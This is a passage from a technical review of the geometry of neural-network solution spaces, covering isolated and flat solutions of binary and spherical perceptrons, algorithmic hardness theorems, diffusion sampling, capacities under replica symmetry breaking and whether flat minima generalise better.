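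A proof that an algorithm succeeds does not necessarily show what kind of solution it finds. For small constraint densities, Abbe, Li and Sly proved that there is a connected cluster of solutions whose most distant members differ in almost all their weights, and that a majority algorithm similar to Kim and Roche's can find it efficiently. Such clusters contain only a tiny share of the solutions, so this result supports the explanation physicists proposed in 2015, that efficient algorithms find these rare clusters and cannot find the isolated solutions. Two theorems from 2026 address the claim about isolated solutions.

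### Stable algorithms

In April 2026, Gong and colleagues proved a limit on finding isolated solutions with stable algorithms when the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers. An algorithm is stable if adding a little fresh noise to the training set changes only a vanishing fraction of the weights it outputs. The algorithm succeeds if its output is close enough to an isolated solution. For binary outputs, this means within 1/36 of the isolation distance, the radius around the solution that must contain no other solution.

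At every constraint density and margin, a stable algorithm succeeds with probability at most about 0.842 in the limit of large N. The proof runs as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on a training set, draw a small ball around its output, and then add the fresh noise. Because the algorithm is stable, its new output falls in the same ball. If it has again found an isolated solution, the ball contains exactly one solution of the new training set. Let s be the probability of this.
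2. An isolated solution has at least one pattern very close to the threshold, since every single flip breaks some pattern. The noise moves this pattern's stability by much more than its distance from the threshold, so the solution survives only about half the time. The other settings in the ball were not solutions to begin with, so none of them has a better chance.
3. No single setting therefore accounts for most of s. This makes it possible to divide the ball into two parts such that the probabilities of finding a solution in each part multiply to at least 2s²/9.
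4. Similar weight settings tend to satisfy the patterns together. Pitt's inequality, a theorem about positively correlated Gaussian variables, then shows that both parts contain solutions at once with probability at least 2s²/9.
5. In that case the ball has at least two solutions, which can happen with probability at most 1 − s. So 2s²/9 ≤ 1 − s, which gives s ≤ 0.842.

The second step also limits the margin of an isolated solution to 2/√N times the largest input value, or about 0.015 for a million weights and half a million Gaussian patterns.

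A limit of 0.842 still allows an algorithm to find isolated solutions most of the time. Gong and colleagues proved a stronger result. If a stable algorithm finds a solution with probability approaching one, the probability that it finds an isolated solution approaches zero. This result covers Kim and Roche's algorithm, which other researchers had already shown to be stable. Gong and colleagues expected the algorithms of Abbe, Li and Sly and of Li, Schramm and Zhou to be stable too, but had no proof.

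The theorem also covers algorithms whose outputs are polynomials in the data, as long as the degree grows more slowly than N/log N. A widely used conjecture links the degree of such polynomials to running time. If it holds here, reliably finding an isolated solution would take nearly exponential time.

Lowering the limit from 0.842 to zero is an open problem, and Gong and colleagues expect it to need new ideas. Their proof rules out the possibility that the ball almost always contains exactly one solution, but it could still contain exactly one quite often. If the number of solutions followed a Poisson distribution, for example, the probability of exactly one could be as high as 37 per cent.

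### Online algorithms

Li and Schoenbach's theorem of November 2026 closes this gap for online algorithms. At every constraint density and margin, the probability that such an algorithm outputs an isolated solution goes to zero as N grows. The algorithm must fix the weights in order but is otherwise unrestricted. It can make random choices, store all the input it has received and run for any length of time.

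The proof looks at the last r weights, where r is smaller than the isolation distance:

1. Two different completions of the weights fixed so far would be less than the isolation distance apart. At most one completion can therefore be an isolated solution, so a successful algorithm has to choose every remaining sign correctly.
2. The remaining inputs are statistically interchangeable. The algorithm must be able to choose the correct sign for any of them if it arrives next. Li and Schoenbach show that, for a suitable r, a successful algorithm almost always chooses the same signs as a simpler one that applies its current rule to all r remaining inputs without learning anything more.
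3. With one fixed rule, the contribution of the last r weights to each stability is a sum of r independent terms and is close to Gaussian.
4. If the completion is unique, flipping any one of its signs breaks a pattern. At least one stability must therefore lie within about √(ln P/r) of the threshold. The probability that the Gaussian sums land in such a narrow range goes to zero when r is large enough.

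The result holds for a much weaker form of isolation than the April theorem requires. The distance to the next solution only has to grow faster than (ln N)⁴, instead of in proportion to N. As N grows, (ln N)⁴ becomes a vanishing fraction of the weights, but it is already about 36,000 for a million weights, so the theorem has little bearing on networks of the size used in experiments. The theorem also covers the symmetric perceptron and many other models. According to the paper's statement on AI use, an AI model suggested an early version of the proof for the ordinary perceptron, which Li and Schoenbach simplified and then extended with further AI help.

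Together with Gong and Li's theorem, this implies that Jo and Lee's algorithm finds atypical solutions. The April theorem was not enough to show this, because nobody has proved that the algorithm is stable.

Neither theorem directly explains the experiments of Baldassi and colleagues. SBPI processes one pattern at a time, which machine-learning researchers also call online learning, but it revises its weights repeatedly, so it falls outside Li and Schoenbach's definition. Monte Carlo, focusing Belief Propagation and BinaryNet also fall outside it. To apply the April theorem to these algorithms, one would first have to prove that they are stable. Both theorems also assume that inputs are independent, and random features are not.

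### Sampling solutions by diffusion

Finding one isolated solution is a different task from sampling all solutions uniformly. El Alaoui and Gamarnik proved that stable algorithms cannot sample approximately uniformly from the solutions of the symmetric perceptron at any constraint density. Straziota, Baldassi and colleagues (2025) later used the replica method in *Generative diffusion for perceptron problems* to study the same question for the ordinary perceptron and one kind of sampler.

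Diffusion models, best known for generating images, turn noise into a sample through many small steps. Here the sample is a solution w* of the perceptron. The algorithm keeps a list h of N numbers, which starts at zero and at time t has the same distribution as

h = t w* + √t × Gaussian noise.

The signal grows faster than the noise, so h eventually reveals the solution. At each step, the algorithm estimates the average of all solutions, giving more weight to those that fit the current h. It then moves h slightly in the direction of this average and adds new noise. Straziota and colleagues estimated this average with Approximate Message Passing, an algorithm related to Belief Propagation that researchers conjecture to be the best of the efficient methods for this task.

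A free entropy calculated as a function of the overlap q between the estimate and w* shows when the estimate is correct. The calculation closely resembles that of Franz and Parisi. If the curve has a single maximum that moves smoothly towards q = 1, the algorithm can follow it. If a second, higher maximum appears at a larger overlap, the algorithm stays at the lower one and its estimate is wrong.

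Straziota and colleagues found that diffusion fails to sample solutions uniformly when the weights are binary. This may be because typical solutions are isolated. Each one forms a separate peak at overlap q = 1, so no gradual path leads to it from low overlap. In the spherical perceptron with negative margin, however, diffusion can sample uniformly over most of the region where replica symmetry holds.

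They then changed the sampling distribution by adding a penalty of −log(s) for each pattern with stability s, which makes solutions with patterns near the threshold less likely. At a temperature of one, a solution's probability is proportional to the product of its stabilities, so lowering one stability from 1 to 0.01 makes the solution a hundred times less likely.

This penalty removes the feature that makes typical solutions sharp. The density of stabilities now falls to zero at the threshold, in proportion to s. With this density, the earlier formula for local energy gives an error proportional to d at short distances, instead of √d. The entropy gained from the choice of flips, about d ln(1/d), then exceeds the loss as d goes to zero, so the estimate no longer predicts an empty zone around the solution.

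Straziota and colleagues calculated that diffusion with this penalty works up to α ≈ 0.65, or about 1,540 weights for 1,000 patterns. They describe this method as the first controlled sampler for the solutions of the binary perceptron, although the threshold relies on the replica method. They also used the penalty in a Monte Carlo search that gradually changed the penalty's shape. In their simulations, this search sampled the new distribution quickly and reliably.

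## Repeating the measurements with continuous weights and deeper networks

Most neural networks have continuous weights. In 2023, Baldassi and colleagues tested how much the findings about flat and sharp solutions depend on binary weights by applying the Franz-Parisi method to the spherical perceptron with negative margin. This is one of the simplest non-convex models with continuous weights, and the volume of its solutions can still be measured. Of the two measures, only local energy is practical in deeper networks.

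### The spherical perceptron with a negative margin

The model has N real-valued weights on a sphere of radius √N and learns random patterns with random labels. A solution must give every pattern a stability of at least κ, where κ is negative, so a pattern can meet the requirement even if the network misclassifies it. A pattern counts as an "error" only if its stability is below κ.

The earlier stretching argument showed why a negative margin makes the problem non-convex, and the part of the sphere that each pattern rules out shows it too. At κ = 0, a pattern rules out half the sphere and leaves a hemisphere, which is convex. At κ = −0.5, it rules out only 31 per cent and leaves a sphere with a hole in it, so the shortest arc between two solutions can pass through the hole. Physicists study the same model as a particle that has to fit between obstacles.

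Baldassi and colleagues found that typical solutions of this model are never isolated. Other solutions fill a positive volume at every distance from them and at every constraint density α up to capacity. If α is low enough, even the curve around a typical solution is monotonic. With binary weights and the same negative margins, typical solutions are isolated at every α above zero, so the difference comes from the weights, not the margin.

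The estimate of local entropy used for binary weights helps explain this. At a short distance d, the patterns rule out all but a fraction e^(−cαN√d) of the weight settings, where c is a constant. There are too few binary settings at short distances for any to survive. Continuous settings at distance d form a surface, so even an exponentially small fraction of them includes infinitely many solutions.

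A typical solution can therefore be sharp without being isolated, although in the binary model a steep rise in training error accompanies isolation. With few patterns per weight and κ = −0.5, the formula for local energy gives a training error of about 4 per cent at d = 0.01, and the error again grows as √d.

Solutions with larger margins are flatter, as in the binary model. At α = 1, Gardner's formula gives a maximum margin of about 0.47, far above the required −0.5. Moving a distance of 0.01 from such a solution would cause errors on fewer than one pattern in a million.

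Calculating the Franz-Parisi curve for these references takes more work than with binary weights. Maximum-margin solutions of the binary perceptron remain distinct, so one can put their overlap directly into the formula. On the sphere, the references merge into a single point as κ̃ approaches its maximum, so their overlap q tends to 1 and several terms in the formula diverge. Baldassi and colleagues had to take this limit analytically, using computer algebra software, before they could evaluate the curve numerically.

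They compared the results with simulations at α = 1. Simulated annealing found solutions whose local entropy matched the curve for typical solutions. It sampled typical solutions efficiently throughout the region where replica symmetry holds, which it cannot do in large binary networks. Focusing Belief Propagation found solutions whose local entropy matched the maximum-margin curve or lay slightly above it, as it had with binary weights.

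### Solutions that minimise the cross-entropy loss

Maximum-margin references are convenient for calculation, but training usually minimises a loss. Baldassi and colleagues therefore also calculated the local entropy around minimisers of the cross-entropy loss given earlier, where the loss takes each stability minus κ as its input.

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the stabilities, and they treated the minimiser as unique. The overlap between references again tends to 1, so this calculation needs a similar limit.

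The comparison used α = 3, κ = −0.5 and a loss scale of γ = 5. A pattern exactly at the threshold then has a loss of about 0.069, and one with a stability 0.5 higher has a loss about a hundred times smaller, so the loss mainly pushes patterns away from the threshold. Networks of 1,000 weights were trained on the same loss with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of patterns, and the local entropy was measured with Belief Propagation. The measurements closely followed the calculated curve.

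This is the most direct link between a Franz-Parisi calculation and a standard training method, because the calculation describes the solutions the method should find. It works partly because the loss is simple, whereas a deep network's loss has many minima, and which one SGD reaches depends on the starting weights and the training procedure. The published comparison also covers only one setting of α, κ and γ.

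### A transition that algorithms can pass

The curve around maximum-margin solutions also develops a dip in this model. At κ = −0.5, Baldassi and colleagues put the local-entropy transition at α_LE ≈ 4.2, below the capacity of about 4.7. With 1,000 patterns, the perceptron therefore needs about 238 weights for wide dense regions of solutions to exist, and about 213 for any solution to exist.

Both focusing Belief Propagation and SGD found solutions beyond the transition when the weights were continuous. With binary weights, none of the tested algorithms did, and focusing Belief Propagation stopped working almost exactly at the transition.

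They attribute the difference to the solutions that remain. Above α_LE in the binary model, these are isolated or lie in balls of limited size. On the sphere, even typical solutions have others around them at every distance. Near capacity they form a hierarchy of nested clusters, which physicists call full replica symmetry breaking. These regions are not especially flat, but algorithms can apparently still reach them. A change in the flattest solutions therefore need not make a problem hard.

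To look for a change in geometry at α_LE, the researchers trained pairs of networks with 2,000 weights and measured the training error along the shortest arc between them. They used 20 training sets with five runs on each. At low α the arcs were almost free of errors, and a barrier appeared close to the predicted transition. They also examined the surface spanned by three solutions. Above α_LE, errors peaked near its centre. (The caption to their plot reverses this inequality, but the main text has it right.)

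Two solutions can be connected even if there is a barrier on the shortest arc between them, because a longer path may go around it. Annesi (2025), in *Statistical Physics Methods for Non-Convex Neural Network Models*, gives an example at α = 1 and κ = −0.5. The direct arc between two typical solutions contains errors, but an error-free arc connects each of them to a solution with a margin of −0.1. The solution set is "star-shaped", meaning that a core of high-margin solutions connects directly to almost all the others. The barriers near α = 4.2 are evidence that the solutions SGD finds have moved apart, but they don't show that the set of solutions has split.

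### How replica symmetry breaking weakens the estimate

The estimate of 4.2 assumes replica symmetry. This assumption works well for the references in the binary perceptron at every density below capacity, but it fails in the spherical perceptron when the margin is negative and α is large enough.

The failure is obvious at κ = −1.5 and α = 22. The replica-symmetric curves show high-margin solutions in less dense regions than low-margin ones, the reverse of the usual order. Some curves also have their main maximum at a short distance, where there should be far less volume. When Baldassi and colleagues allowed one step of replica symmetry breaking for the references, high-margin solutions again had the higher local entropy. The corrected curves also suggested that the transition lies below α = 22, which is consistent with the replica-symmetric estimate of 20.7. Applying the same correction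 to the solutions being counted changed nothing.

They then estimated the transition without choosing a reference:

1. Take m copies of the network that are all solutions and have the same overlap with one another.
2. Calculate the entropy per copy as a function of m and the overlap.
3. For each overlap, find the m at which the number of such groups stops being exponential in N. This selects the most crowded solutions, as in the large-deviation calculation.
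4. Plot the entropy against distance and find the α at which it stops being monotonic.

At κ = −2.5, this method gives α_LE ≈ 280, compared with about 195 from maximum-margin references. Baldassi and colleagues consider the higher value more precise because the method does not require a reference deep in the region where replica symmetry fails.

They expect much smaller errors when κ is close to zero, because the replica-symmetric maximum margin is then nearly correct. Simulations at κ = −0.5 support this. Solutions found by focusing Belief Propagation had roughly the predicted local entropy, even at densities where replica symmetry is known to fail. The value of 4.2 is therefore more credible than the values at very negative margins, but its error is unknown.

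### Gradient descent stops short of capacity

In 2023, the algorithms seemed able to reach capacity. The best estimate of capacity used one step of replica symmetry breaking, which could only give an upper bound, so any remaining gap between the algorithms and the estimate might have been an error in the calculation. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2025) removed this uncertainty by using full replica symmetry breaking.

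They studied the negative-margin perceptron and a network with one hidden layer. Each of the network's K hidden units receives its own separate group of inputs, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are fixed. The labels are random, the network's required margin is zero, and K goes to infinity after the number of inputs per unit does.

A wide network of this kind obeys almost the same equations as a perceptron. The only change is that the overlap q between two sets of weights enters through the covariance of the hidden units' outputs,

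Δ(q) = E_x[ (E_y[ f(√q x + √(1 − q) y) ])² ],

where f is the activation function, which turns a unit's weighted sum into its output, and x and y are standard Gaussian variables. With ReLUs, for instance, two networks whose weights overlap by 0.5 have the same effect on the pattern constraints as two perceptrons with an overlap of 0.43.

Annesi and colleagues solved the equations with 100 steps of replica symmetry breaking. To find the capacity, they calculated how quickly the entropy falls as the required margin rises. This rate diverges at capacity, and its inverse falls to zero along a nearly straight line, which they extrapolated. Nobody has proved that the rate diverges in this way, but their numerical solutions fit it well. The resulting capacities, in patterns per weight, are:

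| Activation function | Replica symmetry | One step of breaking | Full breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| Erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |
| Tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |

Most of the correction comes from the first step. For ReLUs, the full calculation lowers the one-step value by only about half a per cent.

They then ran gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. In the perceptron with κ = −0.5, they used up to 4,000 weights and two million passes through the training set. The probability of success dropped more sharply in larger networks. The drop occurred at α above 4.5 but below the capacity of about 4.7, so gradient descent still finds solutions beyond the estimated α_LE of 4.2. It also fell short of capacity in a second test at κ = −1.5.

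The wide ReLU network also fell short of its capacity of 2.65, but this comparison is less conclusive. The network had 100 hidden units and between 1,000 and 4,000 weights, so each unit had only 10 to 40 inputs, whereas the theory assumes a very large number. The runs were also limited to 100,000 passes.

An overlap gap may explain the shortfall, but the term has two meanings. A gap among typical solutions means that two solutions drawn uniformly almost never have an overlap in some range. The overlap gap property, which can rule out stable algorithms, is much stronger because it requires that no pair of solutions has an overlap in that range.

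Annesi and colleagues calculated where typical solutions of the negative-margin perceptron have a gap. There is none at moderately negative margins such as −0.5, but one appears at more negative margins when α is high enough. Gradient descent fell short of capacity in both cases, so the gap cannot be the general explanation for that failure. Annesi and colleagues did not locate such a gap in the wide network.

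Where typical solutions have no gap, a message-passing algorithm called incremental AMP provably finds solutions all the way to capacity. At κ = −0.5, it should therefore succeed where gradient descent fails. It can also find solutions in part of the region with a gap, because weights that solve a harder problem, with more patterns or a larger margin, also solve the easier one.

*On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) argues that typical solutions are a poor guide to how hard it is to find a solution, because efficient algorithms do not need to sample typical ones. In the binary perceptron, typical configurations stay isolated even if one allows some training errors, yet algorithms still find solutions. Annesi and colleagues suggest that with continuous weights, too, gradient descent favours highly atypical solutions and fails when it can no longer reach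 them. For the wide network, they left open whether a better algorithm could close the gap.

Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, proved a theorem that can be used to study such limits without any assumption about flatness. They determined exactly which distributions of stabilities Lipschitz algorithms, a class that includes many gradient-based methods, can approximately achieve with spherical and binary weights. The answer is an optimisation problem over random processes, so finding a numerical threshold for a particular margin requires further calculation. It is still unknown which distributions are possible at all, regardless of algorithm.

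### A committee machine with nine hidden units

For more complicated networks, Baldassi and colleagues relied on local energy and the overlap between solutions. They first released these results in 2021 and published them in 2022, in the same paper as the binary random-features model.

The first network was a committee machine with continuous weights. A teacher with 2,001 weights labelled 10,005 patterns, and a random layer turned each pattern into N features. The researchers divided the features equally among nine hidden units, each of which voted +1 or −1. They varied N but kept the patterns and the teacher's size fixed.

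A unit's vote changes abruptly when its weighted sum crosses zero, so it has no useful gradient. For SGD, the researchers replaced this step with a smooth curve and made the curve 1 per cent steeper after every pass through the data. After 700 passes it was about a thousand times steeper and almost a step again. They also trained the network with a version of focusing Belief Propagation for continuous weights, which is only approximately valid for this architecture.

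Both algorithms solved fewer than half of the training sets when there were fewer than about 3,600 weights (N/P ≈ 0.36). There were only five training sets, and SGD had five runs on each.

The researchers measured flatness close to the failure point in networks with 3,996 and about 13,500 weights. Solutions were sharper in the smaller network, but even there the training error hardly rose at short distances. At both sizes, focusing Belief Propagation found flatter solutions than SGD. This fits the theory, since focusing Belief Propagation explicitly seeks dense regions.

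Different SGD runs on the same training set found different solutions. Their overlap was highest near the failure point, though still well below 1, and fell as the network gained weights. Each hidden unit has its own inputs, so one can compare the weights directly without first matching up the units.

In a convex model, the solutions shrink to a single point as the network reaches the interpolation threshold, and the overlap between them tends to 1. Baldassi and colleagues therefore took the lower overlap as a sign that smaller networks already had solutions that the algorithms could not find. This argument is weaker in a non-convex model. In the binary perceptron, typical solutions still differ in 22 per cent of their weights at capacity, and the wide two-layer network also has typical solutions with a range of overlaps near capacity. An overlap below 1 shows that the problem has several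 distant solutions, but not how far the network is from its interpolation threshold.

### Five hidden layers and handwritten digits

The second network had five hidden layers of ReLUs and learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. It trained on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard dataset. The researchers reduced each image to its first 10 principal components, which are its coordinates along the directions in which the images vary most. They changed the width of the hidden layers and trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Training took 5,000 updates, each using all the images.

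They trained the network on the correct labels from either a standard random initialisation or an "adversarial" one, which they obtained by first training for 5,000 passes on the same images with random labels. The comparison tests whether starting from weights fitted to random labels leads to a different kind of solution.

The two starting points needed different numbers of weights to fit the data. In both cases, several distant solutions already existed at the network size where training first succeeded, and their average overlap over 10 runs was far below 1. The solutions moved further apart as the network grew, but Baldassi and colleagues found across their experiments that this distance levelled off before reaching the value for unrelated weights.

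The local energy measurements used networks with about 9,000 and 20,000 weights, which correspond to layers of roughly 46 and 69 units. The solutions tolerated small perturbations even near the point where training first succeeded, and they were flatter in the larger network. This held for both initialisations, including the unfavourable one.

Before calculating any distance, the researchers removed the network's symmetries by normalising and aligning the networks, as described earlier.

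### A convolutional network on CIFAR-10

The third network learned to classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into 10 categories. It had four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by one ordinary layer. The number of filters doubled with each convolutional layer, and a parameter C scaled the number in every layer. The researchers trained the network for 200 passes through the training data with either SGD or Adam, using five runs for each.

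They counted a network as a solution if it misclassified at most one training image, because eliminating the last error took a disproportionate amount of computation. By this standard, SGD began to succeed at C = 50 and Adam at C = 60. The number of weights grows roughly as C², so Adam needed about 44 per cent more weights than SGD.

SGD's solutions were measured at C = 54 and Adam's at C = 64, each just above that algorithm's failure point. Training error barely rose at short distances from either algorithm's solutions, and the two kinds of solution looked similarly flat. Because the networks had different sizes, this comparison can't show which algorithm finds flatter solutions. Each algorithm was measured at only one width, so the results also can't show whether solutions became flatter as the network grew.

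The overlap between Adam solutions, averaged over three pairs, again stayed below 1 near the failure point. As in the other networks, solutions were further apart at larger widths.

The first layer of the convolutional network changed less during training than later layers did, so the network somewhat resembles the random-features model, in which the first layer does not change at all. The resemblance is only partial because the trained weights remained a positive distance from their starting values even as the network became very wide.

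### How well the theory transfers

In the experiments, solutions were flat when training first succeeded, they were far apart, and they became flatter with more weights wherever the researchers measured two sizes. Baldassi and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the theory, and the results do not establish more than that.

The main difficulty is that α_LE was not measured independently but estimated from the point at which the algorithms failed. This assumes that the algorithms fail where the dense regions break up, so the experiments cannot test whether the break-up causes the failure. The negative-margin perceptron gives a specific reason to doubt the assumption, because α_LE has been calculated separately for that model and gradient descent succeeds beyond it.

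No one counted the solutions of these networks either. A flat local-energy curve cannot replace a count, because an average error of 0.1 per cent on 10,000 training images still means an average of 10 mistakes, whereas a solution has zero training error.

Monte Carlo search provided a comparison with typical solutions for the binary perceptron. This comparison is also missing for deeper networks, because nobody knows how to sample their solutions uniformly. Adversarial initialisation shows that the starting point matters, but training from it still uses gradient descent and may also favour flat solutions.

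The wide two-layer network is a better test case. Its capacity is now known to about three decimal places, so one can measure how far short of it an algorithm falls. Calculating α_LE for the same network with full replica symmetry breaking would show whether dense regions break up where gradient descent fails. In 2023, Baldassi and colleagues left the corresponding calculation for the simpler negative-margin perceptron to future work because the equations were too hard to solve numerically.

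## Judging whether flat solutions generalise better

A flat solution's training error stays low when its weights change, but its error on new patterns, the test error, may still be high. In the random-features model, the order parameters that give the entropy also give the test error, so one can compare how well different kinds of solutions generalise, including the solutions that algorithms find.

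### The error of one solution and of the average solution

On a new input, the student makes an error if its weighted sum and the teacher's sum have opposite signs. Gaussian equivalence makes the two sums jointly Gaussian, and two such variables with correlation c disagree in sign with probability arccos(c)/π. For a typical solution, Baldassi and colleagues therefore obtain a test error of

ε = arccos(M/√Q_d)/π.

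As in the entropy formula, M is the covariance between the student's sum and the teacher's, and Q_d is the variance of the student's sum. A student that has learned nothing has M = 0 and an error of 50 per cent.

The average of all typical solutions, known as their barycentre, has a lower error:

ε_B = arccos(M/√Q)/π,

where Q is the covariance between the sums of two different solutions. On any new pattern, the sums of the individual solutions scatter symmetrically around the barycentre's sum. The barycentre therefore gives the same answer as a majority vote of all the solutions.

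Averaging typical solutions leaves M unchanged, because they all have the same overlap with the teacher. But it lowers the variance from Q_d to Q by cancelling the parts of the weights on which the solutions disagree. With three patterns per teacher weight (α_T = 3) and unlimited student weights, the saddle-point equations give M ≈ 0.65, Q_d ≈ 1.16 and Q ≈ 0.53. The correlation with the teacher is then about 0.61 for a typical solution and 0.89 for the barycentre.

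Repeating the calculation for solutions with a margin of 1 gives these test errors:

| Required margin | Typical solution | Barycentre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 15% |
| 1 | 21% | 14% |

Increasing the margin improves the generalisation of individual solutions much more than that of their average. High-margin solutions implement more similar rules, so averaging removes less variation. The spread of the projected weights around their average is about 50 per cent of the average's squared length at zero margin and about 12 per cent at a margin of 1.

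Rounding the barycentre to binary weights raises its error only slightly when the network has many more weights than inputs. Each rounded weight shifts the projected weights slightly in the barycentre's direction, and these shifts add up to a signal that grows as √(N/D), while the random part introduced by rounding stays the same size. At α = 0.05 and α_T = 3, there are 60 weights per input, and a rough estimate of the rounded barycentre's error is 16 per cent. A single binary solution can therefore generalise almost as well as the majority vote.

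### Test errors of the algorithms

Baldassi and colleagues calculated the test error at α_T = 3 for typical solutions with margins of 0, 0.107, 1 and κ_max, and for the zero-margin barycentre. In every case, the error falls steadily as the network gains weights. In many convex models, by contrast, the test error peaks near the interpolation threshold and then falls again, which is called double descent.

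They compared the curves with simulations that used 201 inputs. Solutions from simulated annealing had the same test error as typical solutions. Focusing Belief Propagation, which searches for dense regions, found solutions with much lower test error. In strongly overparameterised networks, their error was close to that of the zero-margin barycentre.

A second experiment fixed α at 0.05 and varied α_T, with five training sets and two runs on each. Simulated annealing again matched the typical solutions. Focusing Belief Propagation, SBPI and BinaryNet all had much lower errors, although they search in different ways. BinaryNet, for instance, minimises a smooth loss and does not explicitly favour dense regions.

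Baldassi and colleagues attribute the poor generalisation of simulated annealing to the isolation of typical solutions, but isolation cannot be the direct cause in these simulations. At α_T = 3 and α = 0.05, the network has about 12,000 weights. By the earlier estimate for random labels, a typical solution in a network of that size has hundreds of other solutions a single weight flip away.

The deeper networks give weaker evidence. In the committee machine with nine hidden units, the test error fell as the network grew. Focusing Belief Propagation did slightly better than SGD, and found flatter solutions at the sizes where the researchers measured both. In the digit classifier, random and adversarial initialisation led to different test errors, which levelled off as the network grew. The convolutional network's test error fell steadily with width for both SGD and Adam. None of these comparisons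 varies flatness while holding everything else fixed.

### The margin that gives the best average

Averaging only solutions with a larger margin changes the barycentre. Baldassi and colleagues looked for the margin κ_opt that minimises the barycentre's test error.

At α_T = 3, κ_opt is zero until the network has enough weights to bring α below a threshold α*, where κ_opt becomes positive. Above α*, the best average includes all the solutions, but below it, leaving out solutions with small margins improves the average.

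No such threshold could exist in the plain teacher-student perceptron, where the teacher is a random binary weight vector of the same size as the student. Given the training data, every solution is equally likely to be the teacher, so a majority vote of all the solutions is the best possible predictor, and discarding some of them cannot help. In the random-features model, no student is a copy of the teacher, so this vote is not guaranteed to be the best predictor.

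With unlimited weights at α_T = 3, raising the required margin from 0 to 1 lowers the barycentre's error by less than one percentage point. α* therefore marks a change in the best way to average, but algorithms need not behave differently on either side of it.

### Flatness, margin or closeness to the barycentre?

The solutions that generalise well are flatter than typical ones and have fewer small stabilities. Their test errors suggest that they also lie closer to the barycentre. Any of these properties could explain why they generalise better.

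One argument for flatness itself comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average test error of networks whose weights are drawn from some distribution. Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain that around a flat solution this distribution can be wide while the training loss stays low, which tightens the bound. But the bound applies to the average over the perturbed networks, and the unperturbed solution could do better or worse.

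The case for margin has more direct support. When Baldassi and colleagues ran zero-temperature Monte Carlo with a required margin, larger margins gave lower test errors wherever the search succeeded, in agreement with the theory. Apart from the required margin, nothing in this search biases it towards flat regions. However, the margin also changes the other two properties. Baldassi and colleagues found in their 2021 work that wide flat regions form around high-margin solutions, and the calculation above shows that high-margin solutions cluster more tightly around their average.

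In this model, closeness to the barycentre most directly explains why some solutions generalise better. A perceptron's test error depends only on the correlation between its sum and the teacher's. Flatness and margin are measured on the training set, so selecting for them can lower the test error only if it leads to solutions with a higher correlation. The barycentre has a high correlation because it keeps what the solutions share, and a solution near it has much of this advantage.

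There is also evidence that solutions that generalise well tend to be flat. In *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that separates two clouds of points. Some weight settings reach the lowest possible test error, and the local entropy rises as the weights approach them. Scardecchia reports that, in the plain binary perceptron, the solutions favoured by the large-deviation measure generalise significantly better than typical ones. Both results link flatness to good generalisation, but neither separates flatness from closeness to the barycentre.

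Three measurements could separate the explanations:

- **Match the stabilities.** In a perceptron, two solutions with the same distribution of stabilities have the same margin and the same local energy at every distance. If their test errors still differ, neither margin nor local energy can be the reason. Local entropy and closeness to the barycentre could still explain the difference, and Belief Propagation can estimate both.
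- **Match the closeness to the barycentre.** One could estimate the barycentre with Belief Propagation, group solutions by how strongly their outputs on new inputs correlate with its output, and check whether local entropy still predicts test error within each group. If it does not, flatness adds nothing beyond closeness.
- **Vary the crowding in the theory.** *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* applies the formula for the test error to a student drawn from a group of m copies with a fixed mutual overlap. Increasing m favours more crowded regions. One could compare these students with typical solutions of the same margin.

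Baldassi and colleagues did not make these comparisons in 2022. Their results show that efficient algorithms find flatter solutions that also generalise better, but not that the flatness causes the improvement.

### Curvature and test error in committee machines

If the relation between flatness and generalisation holds broadly, it should also appear in networks with continuous weights. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta, 2026) tests this with the replica method. The teacher and student have the same architecture, in which each hidden unit receives its own group of inputs and only the first-layer weights are trainable. The student minimises a squared loss plus a penalty of strength λ on the size of its weights.

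The loss is smooth, so its Hessian is a meaningful measure of curvature. Annesi and colleagues calculated the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues, their right edge (the curvature in the sharpest direction) and their left edge (the curvature in the softest direction). The separate groups of inputs and the fixed second layer rule out the rescaling and reordering symmetries, so the reparameterisation objection based on them does not apply.

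They varied the number of patterns per weight, α, and checked whether curvature and test error fell together. The student has to reproduce the teacher's numerical output in regression, but learns only the sign of that output in classification.

| Task and regime | Mean curvature | Sharpest direction | Softest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, α below 1 | Falls with test error | Falls with test error | Falls with test error |
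| Regression, α above 1 | Falls with test error | Falls with test error | Rises as test error falls |
| Classification, strongly overparameterised | Falls with test error | Falls with test error | Falls with test error |
| Classification, broken replica symmetry | Almost no relation | Almost no relation | No relation |
| Classification, recovery of the teacher | Can reverse | Can reverse | Can reverse |

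In regression with α below 1, increasing the regularisation strength λ strengthens the relation between the softest direction and the test error. In classification, replica symmetry holds at every α if λ is large enough. If λ is small, the minimisers form a hierarchy of clusters at intermediate α, and the calculation requires full replica symmetry breaking. Annesi and colleagues solved the full equations for some parameter values and found that one-step replica symmetry breaking was a good approximation, so they used it for the comparison.

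In the regime with broken symmetry, the left edge of the data term's Hessian spectrum stays at exactly −λ. The penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue, so the smallest curvature of the full loss is zero throughout this regime and cannot track changes in test error.

With more patterns, the student recovers the teacher's rule and its test error drops sharply. This change is a jump at λ = 0.001 but continuous at a larger λ. After recovery, flatter minima can have higher test errors. In the simulations, a few eigenvalues, one for each hidden unit, also separate from the rest, and their eigenvectors align closely with the teacher's weights. The theory describes only the bulk of the spectrum, so the flatness measures leave out these directions.

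Gradient descent in networks with 2,000 weights and 20 hidden units agreed closely with the theory. However, changing α also changes the training set, so each point on a curve comes from a different loss landscape. Choosing between two algorithms requires comparing different minima of the same landscape, which Annesi and colleagues left to future work.

### When the flattest solutions generalise

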